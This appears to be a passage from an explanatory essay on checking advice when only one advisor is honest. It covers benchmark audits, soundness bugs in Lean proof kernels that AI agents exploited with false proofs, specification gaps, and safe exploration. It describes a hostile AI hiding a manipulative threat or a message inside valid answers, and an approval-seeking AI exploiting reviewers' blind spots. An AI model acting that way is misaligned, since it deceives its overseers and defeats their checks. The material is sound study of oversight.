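OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of problems, as a replacement. According to Hyrax (2026), a later audit by OpenAI found that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public problems were faulty too. An automated review flagged 200 problems, and human engineers flagged 249.

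Adding another imperfect checker can cause more correct answers to be rejected. Iyengar looked at a coding agent's attempts at 492 of the SWE-bench Verified problems. When the agent had one attempt and submitted it without further checks, it solved 32.5% of them. When a language model first had to judge the change more likely right than wrong, the figure fell to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct changes and the agent had nothing else to submit. A strict judge was useful when the agent had four or more attempts. An asker with only one honest advisor is in the same position as the agent with one attempt, however many liars also reply.

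### How reliable are proof assistants?

The strongest general-purpose checkers in use are proof assistants, programs that check mathematical proofs written in a formal language. In Lean, one of the most popular, the author can use any software to write a proof, including AI. A much smaller program, the *kernel*, then checks every step against fixed rules. An asker who trusts the kernel doesn't have to read the proof, but still has to read the statement of the theorem, because it may not say what the author meant.

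This lets people accept proofs that are far too long for most of them to read. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ if $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, and in 2026 Anthropic's Claude wrote a vast proof for Lean. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a screen on which Lean appears to approve a tiny, nonsensical proof. While using GPT-5.6 to review Lean's code, researchers at the security company had found a fault in the way Lean cut up text. The fault was outside the kernel, and Lean's developers corrected it in the next version.

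The kernel also had faults that summer. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve even numbers and replace each odd number $n$ with $3n+1$, you always reach 1. According to the developers' account, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the kernel had failed to check one part of an unusual kind of definition. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the supposed disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows. The developers pushed a fix an hour after Gopinathan reported it.

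An honest author would probably never have noticed this fault, because another part of Lean catches the error in ordinary use. A proof could reach the fault only by sending the definition straight to the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore treats proofs that may contain honest mistakes differently from proofs whose author may be trying to mislead. For the second kind, Lean's developers recommend a separate tool called comparator. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), comparator can block attacks that depend on running the author's program alongside the kernel, such as one Patrick Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not protect against the fault behind the Collatz proof.

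An asker can also run a second kernel written by someone else. The main independent one is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language. A false proof should pass both kernels only if it exploits a fault in each. The Collatz proof passed both Lean's kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda. Lean's kernel failed to check one part of the proof, and that part was written in a way that exploited an unrelated fault in nanoda. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda fault, and nanoda had a fix by the time Lean's fault came to light, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI had seen the report about nanoda. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) advised people who check potentially malicious proofs to update both programs.

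Other faults from the same period show how much depends on the kernels being different. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) lists several that could have let Lean accept a false proof:

- The kernel stored the results of earlier comparisons in a way that could change later ones. OpenAI's internal models found this fault, and an OpenAI agent wrote two false proofs that exploited it. nanoda rejected both.
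- The kernel could mishandle memory on computers with at least 18 gigabytes free. nanoda does not use the same memory system, so it was not affected.
- The kernel could misjudge whether an expression was a mathematical statement. nanoda made the same mistake and accepted the false proof too.

The last case corresponds to the wrong answers that fooled six of the eight judges, but it is much rarer. Kernels can also share faults because they share code. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same fault as the official one in the Collatz case because its author had copied that part of the official kernel's design.

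The developers fixed all of these faults and added further checks, so a proof has to pass more than one. They also collect false proofs to test new kernels. At the end of November 2026, Lean's *Lean Kernel Arena* was testing more than 30 checkers on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. The official kernel and several independent ones judged every proof correctly. A checker written in Fortran accepted six of the invalid proofs. The checker lean4lean accepted none of them, but it rejected some of the valid ones, so an asker who required its agreement could have rejected an honest advisor's proof.

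## What does a valid certificate leave undecided?

Even a checker that makes no mistakes determines only whether a certificate meets the conditions the asker wrote down. Often many certificates meet them, so whoever supplies one also chooses among them. A liar can benefit from that choice while sending a correct answer.

### Choosing among valid answers

Suppose a water company has to cut off each district for one day of repairs, on a Monday, a Wednesday or a Saturday. Two districts that share a border can't lose water on the same day. This is three-colouring, with days as the colours, and the checker compares the days of each pair of neighbours. If you swap Monday and Saturday throughout a valid schedule, neighbours still have different days, so the new schedule is valid too. All six ways of assigning the three days to the three groups of districts pass the check. A liar who owns a restaurant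 in one of the districts can therefore pick a valid schedule that keeps the restaurant's water on that Saturday.

If the region consists of ten islands, each with at least two districts, the liar can reorder the days separately on each island. This turns one valid schedule into $6^{10}$, or about 60 million, valid schedules. There are only about 12 million strings of five letters, so the liar could hide any five-letter word in the choice of schedule, and the checker would find no error.

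In the basic protocol, an asker who only wants to know whether a schedule exists gains nothing by learning who sent a certificate that passes. That asker can even have a machine run the check, report the verdict and delete the schedule unread. But a water company that will use the schedule has a reason to care who chose it. If the company stops at the first valid reply, the fastest advisor determines the schedule. If it picks a valid reply at random, and 99 liars and the honest advisor have each sent one, there is a 99% chance that it will use a liar's schedule.

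Paul Christiano, who later helped propose AI safety via debate, described a more alarming version in his 2010 post *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* A hostile AI much smarter than any person might provide a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, but encode a threat in it that would trick the reader into giving the AI more influence. A program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies might also be a destructive AI. A commenter on the post described the danger as a correct answer whose "degrees of freedom besides correctness" all work against the reader.

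Christiano's remedy was to ask for the shortest proof, and for the alphabetically first one if several were equally short. He proposed rewards and punishments to make untrusted AIs supply it, but later added a note that this scheme "doesn't work at all". The request still makes sense if one advisor is honest, because then the asker doesn't need to control anyone's incentives.

### Asking for the first answer in a fixed order

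Some certificates leave the advisor almost no choice. An advisor who proves that $2^{67}-1$ is composite by sending its two prime factors can choose only which factor to write first, and the asker can remove that choice by asking for the smaller one first.

A schedule needs a stricter rule. Take four districts, where A, B and C all border one another and D borders only C. Write each schedule as four digits, one per district in that order, with 1 for Monday, 2 for Wednesday and 3 for Saturday. There are 12 valid schedules:

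1231, 1232, 1321, 1323, 2131, 2132, 2312, 2313, 3121, 3123, 3212, 3213.

The asker requests the lowest number that passes the check, and the honest advisor sends it, 1231. A liar who wants D to lose its water on a Wednesday can send 1232, which also passes, but the asker takes 1231 because it is lower. This is the rule of taking the best valid submission, with "lowest" as the score, so the asker only has to compare the valid submissions, not prove that 1231 is the lowest.

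However, the honest advisor now has to do more. Suppose it has found only one valid schedule, 2131. The liars can then get any of the four lower schedules accepted, or keep quiet and let 2131 stand. They can again choose the outcome, though from five schedules instead of 12.

An advisor can find the lowest schedule on a large map by settling one district at a time, asking whether any valid schedule starts with 1, then whether any starts with 11, and so on. This takes at most two questions per district. But each "no" is a claim about every schedule that starts that way, so an advisor who found one schedule through luck or patience can't make that claim. Similarly, mathematicians who prove a theorem rarely know whether a shorter proof exists.

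An easier remedy is to accept any valid schedule and then draw lots to decide which group of districts gets which day. This requires no extra work from the honest advisor, but the liar still decides which districts are grouped together. In the example, the liar could pair D with either A or B.

The first answer in a fixed order also isn't particularly good. In the answer 1231, district C loses its water on a Saturday because of how the asker numbered the days. Christiano acknowledged that an answer nobody picked could still be disastrous, for instance if almost all cures for cancer also killed everyone.

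### What the written conditions leave out

The water company may also have forgotten to say that the district with the hospital must never lose its water on a Saturday. This is a *specification gap*, a difference between the property the checker tests and the one the asker wants. Taking the first schedule in a fixed order that meets the stated conditions doesn't help, because that schedule may cut off the hospital's water on a Saturday.

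Even a mathematical proof doesn't guarantee that an answer is what the asker wanted. Suppose an asker wants a program that compresses files and demands a proof that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original. A program that leaves every file unchanged has this property, and the proof takes one line, but the program doesn't make any file smaller.

The tasks in *ExVerus* (2026), a paper on software that repairs proofs about computer programs, had a similar problem. In such a task, a *precondition* states what the program may assume about its input, and a *postcondition* states what must be true when it finishes. The researchers found that many of their tasks had tautological conditions, which are true whatever the program does. For example, if the postcondition for a sorting program is "the list is as long as itself", a program that does nothing satisfies it. The proofs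 were valid, but they didn't show whether the programs worked. The researchers call this a known problem with automatically generated tasks. They screened theirs five times with slightly different prompts, took a majority vote, and kept 67.

Tests can also leave things out. *Veritas* (2026) audited the official checkers of several sets of tasks for AI agents. In DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks, the researchers deleted one block of changes from each reference solution. The checkers still gave full marks in 36 of the 106 tasks. In $\tau^2$-bench, where agents handle customers' requests, the final state of the database is supposed to show whether the agent did its job, but in 24 of 146 tasks an agent that did nothing passed this check.

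A specification may also describe the wrong part of the world. UW PLSE's *When is a Verified Program Secure?* (2026) gives the example of speculative execution, in which a processor guesses what a program will do next and starts on it early. These guesses can leave traces that reveal secrets. Speculative execution happens in the hardware, so a proof about the program alone can't rule out such a leak. According to *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, even when a program is proved to match its specification, attackers can still exploit the gap between the specification and the world.

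The asker could try to write better conditions, but this can be difficult. Two examples come from the discussion under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a 2024 post by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth. In one, a customer orders a piece of software and finds that stating exactly what it should do in a formal language takes at least as much work as writing the software. In the other, a buyer receives a mathematical proof that a certain fridge is the best one for the buyer's own long-term values. The buyer can follow every step and still not know whether to believe the conclusion, because the proof relies on assumptions about those values, and people don't understand their own values well enough to tell whether those assumptions are right.

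*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) sorts tasks by whether anyone can supply missing information of this kind. Some tasks need none. Others become checkable once somebody supplies it, and it then serves as a certificate. In the rest, the right answer depends on something nobody can supply. Suppose two people ask in identical words which fridge to buy, but one would be happiest with the quietest and the other with the cheapest. A checker that sees only the question and the answer must accept the same fridges for both people, so it is wrong for at least one of them.

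Refereed disputes and interactive proofs have this problem too. In the protocols of *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), the asker is too weak to carry out a computation but has a full description of it. The paper leaves open what an asker can do without such a description, as when people train an AI to do a task they don't know how to do themselves.

### How much advice can an asker check?

Researchers disagree about how often people are in this position. Wentworth thinks they usually are, and that the P versus NP question has misled people. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so checking naturally tends to be easier than solving there.

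Wentworth's counterexample is the halting problem, where checking an object for a property is harder than making one that has it. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine, for every program, whether it stops or runs forever.

Critics reply that you don't have to accept an arbitrary object. If you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and get one that needs a precision instrument to measure, you can ask for a taller pile. You can also reject a program that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic when you asked for one that stops.

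For a pool with one honest advisor, this reply is right about the halting problem. The advisor can send a short program with a note that it stops within 1,000 steps, and the asker can run it to check. The asker rejects any program that comes without a manageable number, so liars can't get a program accepted if it never stops. This rule also rejects some good programs, which is fine when any program that stops will do. But when the asker has to judge one particular program, such as the one a bank already uses, or when the only good design the honest advisor knows is complicated, rejecting everything unclear means rejecting the right answer.

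The critics' other reply is that flaws, such as a security hole in a large program, can be very hard to find but are usually much easier to confirm once somebody points them out. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike similarly argues that people are bad at finding bugs in a large body of code, but can judge much more easily whether a possible bug is real if a second AI points to it.

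Suppose an asker has a proposal and consults ten critics, one of whom is honest and can find any flaw in it. The asker can use the coNP protocol, with a flaw as the counterexample. This also works for claims about all inputs, which Wentworth considers the main difficulty. "This program sorts every list correctly" covers infinitely many lists, but if the claim is false, the honest critic sends one list that the program puts in the wrong order. The asker runs the program on that list and sees the mistake.

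One critic can also answer much of the argument in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. Using household goods as examples, Wentworth claims that most have flaws that make the owner's life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. Manufacturers have little reason to improve them because buyers don't know what to look for. One example in the comments is a desk and screen that hold the neck at a slightly awkward angle, so that it hurts hours later for no obvious reason. An honest critic is most useful in cases like this, because someone who has been told about the angle can measure it before buying the desk.

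The protocol has three weak points, though. The first is that the critic has to find the flaw. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) gives a formula for the share of claims that are still wrong after $m$ critics have looked at them,

$$\alpha\left[c+(1-c)(1-s)^m\right].$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share that was initially wrong, $c$ is the fraction of these errors in a blind spot that all the critics share, and $s$ is the chance that a critic catches and corrects any other error. If $\alpha = 0.2$, $c = 0.1$ and $s = 0.5$, ten critics reduce the errors from 20% to just over 2%, and a thousand more can't get below 2%. Adding one critic without the blind spot would reduce errors more than adding the thousand. So an honest critic may not be enough if it shares the others' blind spot.

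Confirming a flaw can also be hard work. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematical experts mark 200 AI-written solutions to competition problems step by step. This took more than 500 hours with several rounds of review, or over two and a half hours per solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the three models that wrote the solutions, needed at most about 15 minutes for each. On this evidence, checking a proof without help can take far longer than writing it. The solutions averaged about nine steps, so a critic who points to the first wrong step saves the reader most of the work, provided the critic is good at finding errors. GPT-5, the best of the 29 AI checkers tested, averaged about 71% across sound and faulty solutions when it had to identify the first error or say there was none. The weaker checkers marked nearly every step as correct.

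Wentworth argues that we can learn little from experience about flaws that people can't confirm, because people would mostly fail to notice them. Jury trials may be an example, since a lawyer can point out exactly what is wrong with the other side's argument and the jury may still not see it. Juries can also go wrong for other reasons, as someone points out in a reply. The critics answer that we can look for flaws that take an expert one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and see how common they are. They cite the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. Laypeople can usually recognise the trick soon after somebody shows it to them. And if the asker can't follow an explanation of a security hole, the person explaining it can demonstrate it by breaking in.

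A successful break-in proves that a flaw is dangerous, but not every flaw allows one. A critic may show that something goes wrong without settling whether it puts anyone in danger, as with the reproducers sent to curl.

The third weak point is that silence means something only if the asker is sure that at least one critic is honest. Without that assurance, the asker faces the problem described in Schneier on Security's *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016), which quotes the researcher Cormac Herley. Observation can show that a system is insecure, but not that it is secure. An attack can therefore refute the claim that a precaution is sufficient, but nothing can refute the claim that it is necessary. A liar in the pool could use this to load the asker with one pointless precaution after another, so the asker should ignore any warning that comes without a demonstrated attack.

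Fixing flaws one by one may not lead to a sound proposal either, because a repair can create a new flaw. A medical test that declares everyone sick never misses a sick person, but it alarms every healthy one. If the designer fixes this by declaring everyone healthy, the test misses every sick person. Critics could send the designer back and forth between these two tests indefinitely.

The most recent work in the dispute is about which kinds of research AI systems could safely take over. In the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is optimistic about research that people can judge by experiments or formal methods. But people judge conceptual research mainly by thinking about it, and experts already disagree about which existing work is any good. Carlsmith hopes to use AI on the first kind of research to develop better ways of judging the second.

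Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, are more worried, even about AI systems that aren't trying to deceive anyone. An AI trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers miss, and people may be unable to evaluate some of its arguments. They also point out that several studies concluding that a system is safe can all be wrong together if they depend on the same doubtful assumption. An honest critic can point out the shared assumption, and the asker can confirm that the studies share it. But how likely the assumption is to be false, and how much the conclusion depends on it, remain matters of judgement that a liar can dispute indefinitely.

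So the reply about flaws is strong for software bugs and wrong steps in a proof, where the critic can show the asker the specific error. Wentworth's pessimism fits better where the critic can only offer an opinion.

### Advice that can be tested only by following it

Advice such as "the ice will hold" is different again, because the asker may have to act on it to find out whether it is true.

An asker faces a machine with two buttons. One pays out a coin every time the asker presses it, and the other destroys everything the asker owns. The asker cannot see beforehand which is which. The honest advisor, who has watched someone else use the machine, says the left button is safe, while a liar says the right one is.

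No certificate can prove which button is safe if the asker can't observe the difference before pressing one. Let $x$ be everything the asker can observe beforehand, and suppose the checker $V(x,w)$ accepts some message $w$ as proof that the left button is safe. Now consider a second world where the left button is the destructive one but $x$ is the same. A liar in that world can send the same $w$, and the checker will accept it again because its inputs haven't changed, even though the conclusion is now false. A sound checker must therefore reject $w$ in both worlds, so even an honest advisor can't convince the asker. More computing power doesn't help, because the asker is missing a fact that can't be computed from $x$.

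The same obstacle arises in *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. Researchers measure such a program by its *regret*, the amount of reward it misses compared with the best possible strategy. If regret grows more slowly than time, the program's average loss per step shrinks towards zero. According to *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019), most proofs that limit regret assume either that the program can start afresh repeatedly or that its environment has no traps, meaning mistakes it can never undo. The two-button machine has a trap and allows no second start. In one of the two worlds, a program that has to learn by experiment will have at least a 50% chance of pressing the wrong button.

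Kosoy proves a limit on regret without either assumption by letting the program occasionally delegate an action to an external advisor. The proof covers only environments with finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses. In the example, the advisor presses the left button, a coin comes out, and the program observes what the button does. But the program never checks the advisor's choice in advance, so if the advisor pressed the wrong button, the program would lose everything too.

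The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) hands control to a trusted mentor whenever its uncertainty suggests that continuing would be risky. The paper proves that the agent's regret relative to the best mentor grows more slowly than time, and that the agent, while acting on its own, won't trigger any given event with a simple description until a mentor has. Both guarantees depend on how good the mentors are. If a mentor causes a disaster, the second guarantee no longer prevents the agent from causing it again.

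These mentors differ from the honest advisor in a certificate pool because the learner knows whom to follow. If ten advisors recommended different buttons and the learner couldn't tell which one was honest, it would again not know which button to press.

An asker without a mentor can decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies a program that may abstain when a situation looks unfamiliar and experiments only when a mistake is guaranteed not to be catastrophic. This works if some situations are close enough to familiar ones. The paper proves that if every situation is far from familiar ones, the program can't explore safely, and its regret must grow at least in proportion to time.

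With a pool of advisors, the asker could adopt a rule of acting only if nobody objects. One honest advisor who knows about the trap is then enough to prevent the disaster, but a single liar can stop the asker from ever acting by objecting to everything. When flaws are checkable, a baseless objection fails the check and the asker loses only a little time. Here the asker can't check a warning like "that button will ruin you", so it sounds the same from the honest advisor and from the liar. Doing nothing isn't always safe either, since a patient who needs an operation this week can't wait until all the advisors agree.

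Experiments can sometimes make such advice checkable. If the asker can drill a hole in the ice and measure its thickness, or try a drug on cells before giving it to people, the observations $x$ are no longer the same in both worlds. The asker still has to judge how well the small test predicts the real thing.

Bowkis and colleagues see this as the central difficulty in judging whether an advanced AI is safe. Researchers can't test the system where it could do serious harm, so they have to run substitute tests and decide how much the results show. In most sciences, later experiments expose a mistaken judgement, but here an overly optimistic verdict could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone notices the error. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* contrasts this with work on making AI more capable, where developers who fail can always try again.
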